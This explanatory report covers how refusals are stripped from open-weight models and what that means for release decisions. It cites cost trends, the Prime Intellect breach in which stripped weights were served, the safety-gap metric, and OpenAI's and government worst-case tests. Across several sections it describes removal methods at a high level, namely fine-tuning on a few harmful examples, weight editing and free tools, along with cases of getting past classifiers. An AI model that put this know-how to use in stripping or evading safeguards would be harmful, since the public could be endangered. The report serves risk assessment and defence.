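# Removing and restoring refusals in open-weight AI models, and what this means for deployment-time safeguards

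## Weights, refusals and deployment-time safeguards

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download in the form of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on the developer's or another company's machines, and users reach it over a network. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Hosts add protections around the model, such as filters, usage monitoring and account checks. Someone who has the weights can run the model without those protections, and can train the refusals out of it or back in.

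People who have a model's weights can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and study how the model behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these benefits in *International AI Safety Report 2026* and put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, greater customizability, local use and adaptation, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. The first three are inseparable from the last two, which causes much of the dispute over releasing weights.

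### What the weights contain

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and the final weights are saved in a file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) in a file of 60.8 GiB. The larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB.

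Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns language, facts, programming and science from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that researchers struggle to remove it afterwards.

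Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Next, it has the model write responses to prompts, scores them on criteria that include correctness, helpfulness and safety, and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Refusals come from post-training. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, and anyone with the weights and some computing power can do it.

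Refusal is a trained behavior, stored in the same billions of weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry and grammar rather than in a separate list of forbidden topics. Anyone who copies the weights also copies this behavior, and further training can change it. It is also incomplete from the start. When OpenAI tested the unmodified gpt-oss-120b on difficult conversations in eleven categories of disallowed content, the share of responses its graders did not judge unsafe ranged from 69% to 97%.

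### What surrounds a hosted model

Bengio and colleagues distinguish models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Deployment-time safeguards are part of the system. The table lists the main ones, most of which appear in their report or in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

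| Safeguard | Where it runs | What the host can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | On the host's servers, often as separate AI models beside the main one, during the conversation | Block an answer, or pass the request to a weaker model |
| System prompt | In text that the host places ahead of each conversation | Change behaviour quickly, with no retraining |
| Monitors of reasoning and tool use | On the host's servers, while the model works | Flag or stop misbehaviour by the model itself |
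| Offline monitoring | On the host's servers, over stored conversations | Find jailbreaks and misuse spread across many requests |
| Account checks | At sign-up and in the access system | Vet users who need looser limits, close abusive accounts |
| Bug bounties and threat intelligence | Outside the software, among paid testers and contractors | Learn of new weaknesses and repair the filters |
| Rollback or withdrawal | In the host's control over which version runs | Return to an older version or end the service |

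Hosts keep adding deployment-time safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, which it said takes significant computing power. Anthropic now requires all traffic on its most capable class of models to be kept for 30 days, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show how much a product's behaviour can depend on components outside the weights. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, whereas organisations must apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that separate classifiers would detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and route them to a weaker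 model. More than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Filters of this kind can be a serious obstacle, but they don't apply to a person running a downloaded model. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked testers to get past an early set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic later deployed smaller classifiers and warned that they might be less robust.

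A filter's block can look exactly like a refusal to a user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that users experience the company's over-cautious filters as the model refusing reasonable requests. When someone tries a model through a host before downloading it, some of the apparent refusals may come from a filter that is not part of the download.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

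Writers on open-weight models use "reversible" and "irreversible" for at least three different things, and the answers differ.

- Removal: can someone take the refusals out of a model? Yes. The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the word in this way when it warns that protective modifications "can often be reversed" by people who know how to fine-tune.
- Restoration: can someone put refusals back into a copy that has lost them? In principle yes, by training in the other direction, though how well the new refusals hold is a matter for testing. The repair reaches only the copies that people choose to repair.
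- Recall: can the developer take back a release? No. Bengio and colleagues mean this when they call the sharing of weights irreversible.

A company that wants to run a downloaded model for its own customers cares mostly about restoring refusals. The ability to restore them gives little reassurance to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because the people most likely to misuse it have no reason to restore its refusals.

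### The argument in five steps

The case for treating an open-weight release differently from a hosted one runs as follows.

1. Deployment-time safeguards do not travel with the weights.
2. Refusals do travel, but people can remove them cheaply.
3. The capability remains after the refusals have gone.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. So developers and regulators should judge a release by what the model can do without safeguards.

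Step 1 is nearly true by definition, because the filters and account checks run on somebody else's computers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is valuable, but they add that a user who has the model can trivially disable it. OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss through its own API, and the model's licence lets others modify and redistribute it. The company tells developers that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. A third-party host, meaning a company that runs another developer's open-weight model as a service, can supply such safeguards, but they apply only to that host's customers. Step 1 would be wrong if someone showed that a filter or monitor could keep working on a machine whose owner wanted it off. Bengio and colleagues mention hardware as one place where deployers can monitor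 use, and a check built into the chip would count if the owner could not disable it.

Many people have already acted on step 2. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. These models often carry the label "abliterated" or "uncensored", and researchers measure the change by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Because removal takes little effort, some developers have built safeguards designed to resist it. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is therefore to make removal onerous. Step 2 would fail if determined outside attackers could remove a safeguard only at about the cost of training a comparable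 model from scratch, because having the weights would then give them no advantage.

This kind of attack can also work on hosted models. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, and several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite weakened safeguards through such services. But the host keeps the altered copy and can shut it down.

Step 3 relies on the claim that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, while refusal training mostly determines whether the model will share it. The chemical weapons challenge offers some support for this. Anthropic compared the answers that successful testers extracted with those of "helpful-only" models, the industry's term for versions that comply with harmful requests. The helpful-only answers contained more of the relevant detail on seven of the eight questions and scored slightly lower on the other. In the widest case, they averaged 9.6 against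 6.0. The comparison is imperfect because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, but it suggests that tricking a model past its safeguards yields less relevant detail than removing the safeguards.

Two kinds of evidence would count against step 3. Removing refusals might damage a model so badly that it answers everything but gets most of it wrong. Or the model might never have learned the dangerous knowledge, if the developer left that material out of the training data. This practice, called data filtering, is the most direct reply to the argument because it leaves less for a model to reveal once its refusals have been removed. Both possibilities have to be checked for each model.

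For step 4, Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. One was the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

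OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and hoped that people would switch. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can't add protections or revoke access after release.

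A company that hosts a model can suspend access to it and update its safeguards after release. On June 12, 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both for all users because a US export order barred foreign nationals and the company could not verify nationality in real time. The order followed a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. A similar order could stop official downloads of an open-weight model, but it would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

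Bengio and colleagues consider the removal of a model from the big sharing sites a significant barrier to casual misusers, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. Step 4 would fail if takedowns regularly kept motivated people from getting a popular model too, or if a developer could make released weights expire in a way that users could not undo. A developer that hosts a model without releasing it can recall it only while the weights stay secret. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, but a thief would have a copy of the weights, just as someone who downloads an open model does.

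The safety gap is the difference between what a model will do for a harmful request with its safeguards and without them. Developers should test an open-weight model both ways, because a determined attacker will use the version without safeguards. OpenAI accepted this reasoning for gpt-oss. Before release, it trained the refusals out of an internal copy, gave that copy extra training in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas.

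The rule could be weakened by evidence that nearly all misuse comes from people who use a model as released, since its default refusals would then deserve most of the attention. Bengio and colleagues agree that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But once one person has published a copy without safeguards, others only need to download it, so the average user's skill is a poor guide to how many people can use such a model.

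A more basic objection is that a model's abilities without safeguards are not enough to determine how much harm its release would add. This added risk, called marginal risk, is measured against what people can already do with existing models and other sources. OpenAI also made this comparison and found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the deliberately altered gpt-oss-120b. Bengio and colleagues see a problem with relying on such comparisons, because a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still raise the total substantially.

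## How quickly refusals can be removed

In October 2023, two groups of researchers reported using fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals, one for less than 20 cents and the other for less than $200. Removal has since become faster and easier, and people can now download thousands of models whose refusals have already been removed.

### The first prices, 2023 to 2025

The 20-cent result came from a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned it through a service OpenAI offered its customers. They collected 330 harmful requests in eleven categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten harmful examples. For a small Llama 2 model,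 whose weights Meta had published, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty.

OpenAI screened customers' training data, but Qi and colleagues saw no sign that the screening caught their examples. A second set of ten examples contained nothing overtly harmful and had nearly the same effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged that set. A host that sells fine-tuning therefore can't rely on inspecting the training data, but it can still filter the altered model's output.

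Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. The same researchers trained both models on ordinary public collections of instructions and answers, which a business might use to adapt a chatbot. With one such collection, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting figure is higher than 1.8% because this test used a different system prompt.) The Llama model's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Every harmless collection they tried weakened refusals to some degree, and the models tended to answer requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than other harmful requests. A company that downloads a model and trains it for customer service can't assume that the developer's refusals are still intact.

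Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) obtained the $200 result, reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, on a much larger model. It had 70 billion parameters and was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. Their budget covered renting one chip and producing the training examples. Given 783 harmful questions, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). On a separate public set of 520 requests, the altered model also refused 5 (about 1%).

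A human annotator read the altered model's answers to the 783 questions, so the figure does not depend only on software that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". The model also answered most requests in the copyright category, which the training examples had not covered. It kept its general ability, scoring 0.63 on a broad exam of academic subjects, against 0.62 for the original, and 0.83 on a test of common sense, against 0.82. Lermen and colleagues kept the altered weights and the training examples private to limit misuse.

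Removing refusals also became faster and cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the computing needed at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, a GPU-hour being one hour's use of one of the chips that run AI models. Removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 in rented computing. The earlier $200 also paid for training examples, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is too large for that to explain. The change fitted into a file of under 100 MB that other people could add to their own copies of the model.

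*Illusory Safety* (2025) covers DeepSeek's R1 and the strongest hosted models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. It concludes that fine-tuning safety had not advanced dramatically since the first studies, although capabilities had.

### Removal in 2026

By 2026 removing refusals no longer took a research team. In May the Financial Times used a free tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its report *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, syndicated in The Irish Times. The altered model answered questions on subjects that the original had refused to discuss. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, also got an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 to produce code for stealing credit card details. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing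 all open models".

In the newspaper's test, it took ten minutes to produce a model that answered some forbidden questions. The newspaper gave no compliance rate, so it's unclear how many refusals were left. Other figures in the same report come from the tool's developer, who has an obvious interest in large numbers. He said that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times.

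Hugging Face had over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Alice's chief executive told NPR that removing refusals once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. Because the models run on their owners' machines, listings and downloads don't show what people do with them. Some uses are legitimate, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks, but a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building.

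Companies also sell models with their refusals removed. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on October 17, 2026. *Research Sheds New Light On DeepSeek's Safety Risks* (Wright, 2026) reported that a US start-up released a version without refusals six days later, as a cheaper alternative to the start-up's main product. Those six days include any preparation and marketing, so removing the refusals may have taken much less time.

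Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, ran a pilot test that put almost 2,500 prompts, drawn from real terrorist uses, to 27 models (*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026). Two of the models had had their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The other models also often supplied the requested content. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. When the testers presented a request as research without changing its technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The two models with refusals removed shared the bottom of the ranking with two models from the French company Mistral. The effect of removing refusals therefore depends on how often the original model refused, and the original may have complied with some of those requests if the user had only given a different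 reason.

Two stripped models are too few to establish a typical rate. The pilot also used only single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 types of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. The organisation expects the real risk to be higher, because a determined user would ask again after a refusal.

### The Prime Intellect incident

A security breach at Prime Intellect, a third-party host of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and other models, provided a clearer before-and-after comparison. According to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced V4.1 Flash on some machines with a copy that had its refusals removed. That copy answered customer requests sent to those machines from 01:24 UTC on November 8, 2026 until 06:35 UTC on November 10, a little over 53 hours.

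The intruder did not have to remove the model's refusals, because weights with the refusals removed were already publicly available. The rest of the setup stayed the same, including the software that formats conversations and breaks text into tokens. The company later tested the modified weights on three standard sets of harmful prompts.

| Collection of harmful prompts | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the stripped copy |
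|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 (98%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 (97.1%) | 2 of 313 (0.6%) |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 (82.5%) | 0 of 240 (0%) |

In total, refusals fell from 600 of 653 prompts (91.9%) to 3 (0.5%). Removing refusals did not affect scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or τ-bench, which measures how well a model carries out tasks with software tools. A customer who monitored only the quality of the model's work would probably not have noticed the swap, but testing the model with a few harmful prompts would have revealed it.

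Prime Intellect does not log requests, and it found no evidence that the intruder had recorded any or had altered other models. The lack of logs protects customers' privacy, but it leaves the company with no record of what the model answered after its refusals were removed. The company contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs from that period.

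The breach exposed a risk for people who use open-weight models through a host without downloading them. They rely on the host to run the right weights, and it is easy to find a copy of a popular model with its refusals removed. An intruder targeting a model with secret weights would have had no such copy ready to install.

### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

Post-training is short compared with pretraining, and it adds a fairly general tendency to refuse. Because the same tendency applies to many subjects, a small change to the weights can weaken it across most of them and leave the model's knowledge of those subjects largely intact. Qi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their ten-example experiment, writing that safety training seems to produce "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

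### Effects on the rest of the model

Removing refusals usually doesn't ruin a model's performance on general tests, which makes the ease of removal more important. The evidence includes the results for V4.1 Flash and Llama 2 and a comparison of 24 open-weight models in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026). In that comparison, one model's score on a broad knowledge exam fell by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1 after removal, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.006. Such exams contain ordinary questions, so they don't measure whether a model's dangerous answers are correct once its refusals are removed.

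Removing a model's refusals can change its other behavior even when its benchmark scores stay the same. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with versions whose refusals had been removed. Each model read the same analysts' briefings and predicted whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the next week. Over 18 weeks, each model made five predictions per stock per week, for a total of 21,600 across the four models. The original models never refused the task, so any difference had to be a side effect of removing refusals.

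Stripped Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and stripped Qwen 7.4 points more often. The market rose over the period, but the gap also appeared in weeks when it fell. When asked to state the case against their own decisions, both stripped models used fewer words of doubt than the originals. The rate per hundred words fell from 3.68 to 2.73 for Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 for Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at predicting prices.

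The optimism result is the strongest because Fafuła committed to that test before collecting the data, whereas he chose the list of doubt words afterwards. The study used a single task, in Polish, with the models playing one role. Both models with refusals removed came from the same maker, and another maker's copies might shift in other ways.

Some damage that appears to come from removing refusals is caused by how the model was packaged. The stripped Gemma download included an outdated template that garbled the model's instructions, so Fafuła had to redo a complete run with the correct template. In an earlier pilot, the original and stripped models were compressed with different software, and one of the main findings disappeared in a cleaner comparison. People who find that a stripped model performs badly may be seeing similar faults.

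These side effects matter most to someone who wants a stripped model for legitimate work, such as a security team that lets one make decisions unsupervised. They are a weak deterrent to misuse, because a person who wants an answer that the original model refused to give has little reason to care about side effects such as greater optimism about Polish shares.

### Newer and larger models

So far, refusals have not become uniformly harder to remove with each new release. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five newer open-weight models with their predecessors. Retained refusal in the newer model ranged from 26 percentage points lower than in its predecessor to 37 points higher, depending on the pair and the approach. Young limited the effort spent on each model, so a more persistent attacker might remove the refusals that survived.

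A model's size doesn't reliably protect it either. Hadetskyi and colleagues at the security company Cracken AI applied the same procedure to 24 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, and recorded how far refusals fell.

| Model | Parameters | Largest fall in refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.8 billion | 1.4 |
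| Mistral-Large | 123 billion | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 22.8 |

Hadetskyi and colleagues think that the type of safety training predicts resistance better than size does. The two Qwen models complicate that explanation, because they list the same type of training for both. The measurements are also somewhat rough, because software counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. Young found that such a count differed from an AI judge's verdict by an average of seven points per model. An error of that size could obscure the smaller differences among the 24 models, but it can't explain the near-total loss of refusals in V4.1 Flash.

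A model with a zero in the table may still be vulnerable to removal, because the experiment aimed to remove only refusals about cybersecurity and keep the others. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can strip refusals from models that resisted their procedure, including Mistral-Large, though those tools remove refusals on all subjects.

The narrower attempt partly succeeded on Kimi K2, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the researchers' own prompts, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused every request for explicit content and between 44% and 88% of requests in the other categories. On prompts from public collections, cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51%. The altered models complied less often the more a request differed from the examples used to alter them. Some refusals can therefore survive an attempt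 to remove them, and a model that refuses most harmful requests may still have lost its refusals on one subject.

Larger models do need more expensive hardware. Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 TB, far too much for a $400 laptop, and Hadetskyi and colleagues used eight data-centre chips. Even so, their whole experiment took about 600 GPU-hours, an average of 25 per model. The computing for a fine-tuning test of Kimi K2.5, a later version, cost less than $500 in an April 2026 evaluation, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. A small company or a determined individual could afford to rent the machines for this. Running a ready-made copy of that size with its refusals removed still takes powerful hardware, or a host willing to provide it.

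## Testing what a model can do without refusals

Before releasing a new model, developers usually measure how often it refuses harmful requests, but the result may be a poor guide to how altered copies will behave once the weights are public. For example, on one set of questions about creating biological threats, human experts score about 20% and the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores about 0% because it always refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a copy trained to comply and then trained further in biology scored higher than the experts.

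A model may score zero on a test because it has no knowledge of the subject, or because it has a great deal and refuses to answer. Testing the model while it still refuses doesn't show which is the case.

### Competence and compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a study from the research group FAR.AI, separate the two possibilities. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, and estimate it with a product:

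effective dangerous capability = competence × compliance rate

Competence is the share of questions in a dangerous field that the model gets right. The safety gap is then the effective dangerous capability of the model with its refusals removed, minus that of the original model.

In an invented example, a model answers 60% of test questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. Removing its refusals lowers competence to 58% but raises compliance to 98%, which brings effective dangerous capability to about 57%. The safety gap is the difference, 54 percentage points. Competence would have had to fall to about 3% to cancel out the rise in compliance.

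Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. Without that assumption, the original model in the example could correctly answer anywhere from 0% of harmful requests, if it complies only when it doesn't know the answer, to 5%, if it complies only when it does. The range for the stripped model is only 56% to 58%, because it answers nearly everything. Multiplying is therefore more reliable for the stripped model than for the original, and the stripped model matters more for a release.

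A direct test would give the model realistic dangerous requests and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski's team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk, so they measured competence and compliance separately. They measured competence with a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the software records which of the four options the model gives the highest probability, even when its most likely reply is a refusal. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks and had an AI judge decide whether each reply complied.

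These substitutes can make a model look more capable than it is. Once it stopped refusing, a model that knew nothing could still get about 25% of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones, the product will overstate the danger. The figures are better for comparing models than for judging whether any one of them could help someone build a weapon.

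### How the gap changes with size

The researchers tested models from Meta's Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed refusals in more than one way, and the table gives the biology results after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, a method they used at every size. Effective capability and the gap are calculated from their accuracy and compliance figures, and differences of a point are due to rounding.

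| Model and parameters | Accuracy of the original | Compliance, before and after removal | Effective capability, before and after | Safety gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 57% | 2%, 58% | 1%, 33% | 32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 66% | 3%, 70% | 2%, 47% | 45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73% | 0%, 73% | 0%, 53% | 53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82% | 18%, 78% | 15%, 64% | 49 |
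| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 85% | 3%, 80% | 3%, 68% | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 51% | 74%, 51% | 38%, 23% | −15 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 67% | 75%, 79% | 50%, 53% | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 75% | 43%, 98% | 32%, 74% | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 81% | 20%, 95% | 16%, 78% | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 84% | 21%, 92% | 18%, 77% | 60 |

Removing refusals changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in every model except the smallest Qwen, where accuracy fell from 51% to 45%. This supports the claim that refusal training mostly controls whether a model outputs information it has learned.

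Dombrowski's team conclude that the gap widens with model size. This holds overall, though not at every step, and the reasons differ between the two families. Most of the original Llama models refused nearly everything, so their gap grew mainly because the larger models had more knowledge and complied more often once altered. The small original Qwen models rarely refused, and much of the growth in Qwen's gap came from the larger originals refusing more often, which is an improvement in the released models.

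A small gap can therefore mean that the original model already complied with most harmful requests. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen complied with three-quarters of them, so its gap is only three points. A person comparing only the original Qwen models would rate the 72-billion-parameter one, at 18%, as much safer than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, at 50%. With refusals removed, the order reverses, with the larger model at 77% and the smaller at 53%. For a release decision, the figure after removal is more useful than the gap, which mainly measures how much the refusals were preventing.

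That figure also depends on how well the testers remove refusals. When they edited the 8-billion-parameter Llama's weights directly, without further training, compliance reached 98%, compared with 73% after fine-tuning, and the gap rose from 53 points to 73. The edited model's answers to ordinary trivia questions scored 92% for quality, compared with 93% for the original model and 70% for the fine-tuned one. A developer that tried only fine-tuning would have concluded that removal was less complete and more damaging than it had to be.

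The study covers two model families with fairly ordinary safety training. It doesn't show whether every family follows the same pattern, or how a model built to resist tampering would score.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A well-funded attacker could remove a model's refusals and also train it to be better at a dangerous task. OpenAI tested the effects of both on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025.

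Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to gather specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few outsiders would have.

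Researchers first rewarded a copy of the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with modest adjustment the model kept its scores on difficult science questions. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used a web browser and specialist material, and the cybersecurity training used 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

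They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
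|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly above all three |

On four more biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above a version of R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

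Extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working independently, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take about 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

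OpenAI gave gpt-oss the extra training and web access but did not retrain the other open-weight models in the comparison, although it worked around their refusals where necessary. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The bias strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little to what people could already download, but it also means the study underestimates what an attacker could have done with the existing models.

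OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already publicly available, but would not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to the decision to release the weights, though OpenAI also considered how an attack might unfold and which safeguards were available. It also matters that OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological capability. The company had treated its newer ChatGPT Agent as "High" since July 2025.

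#### What the test could not show

An experiment like this cannot establish what a model could do in the worst case. Wallace's team trained the models on a small, incomplete dataset that had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the models simple tools, although more elaborate setups had improved results elsewhere. They did not try to restore biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Each of these choices could have left some capability undiscovered.

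Most of the biology tests used harmless questions about skills that an attacker would also need. No novice tried to carry out laboratory work with the model's help, so the study didn't directly measure the kind of assistance that OpenAI's threshold describes. The scores were also noisy. The team left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little extra training would not be enough to reach it.

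The result also reflects the training methods and tools available in August 2025. These keep improving, and anyone who has already downloaded the weights can apply the new ones. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of further training, or more time spent reasoning, can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised, and that researchers poorly understand these untapped abilities in open-weight models.

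### The government test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the hosted version of a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had made the hosted version available on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two agencies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

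One test gave models 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measured how far they got towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious outcome, which was running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. The leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and a route was deliberately left open, so the result suggests a threat to small, poorly protected companies more than to well-defended ones.

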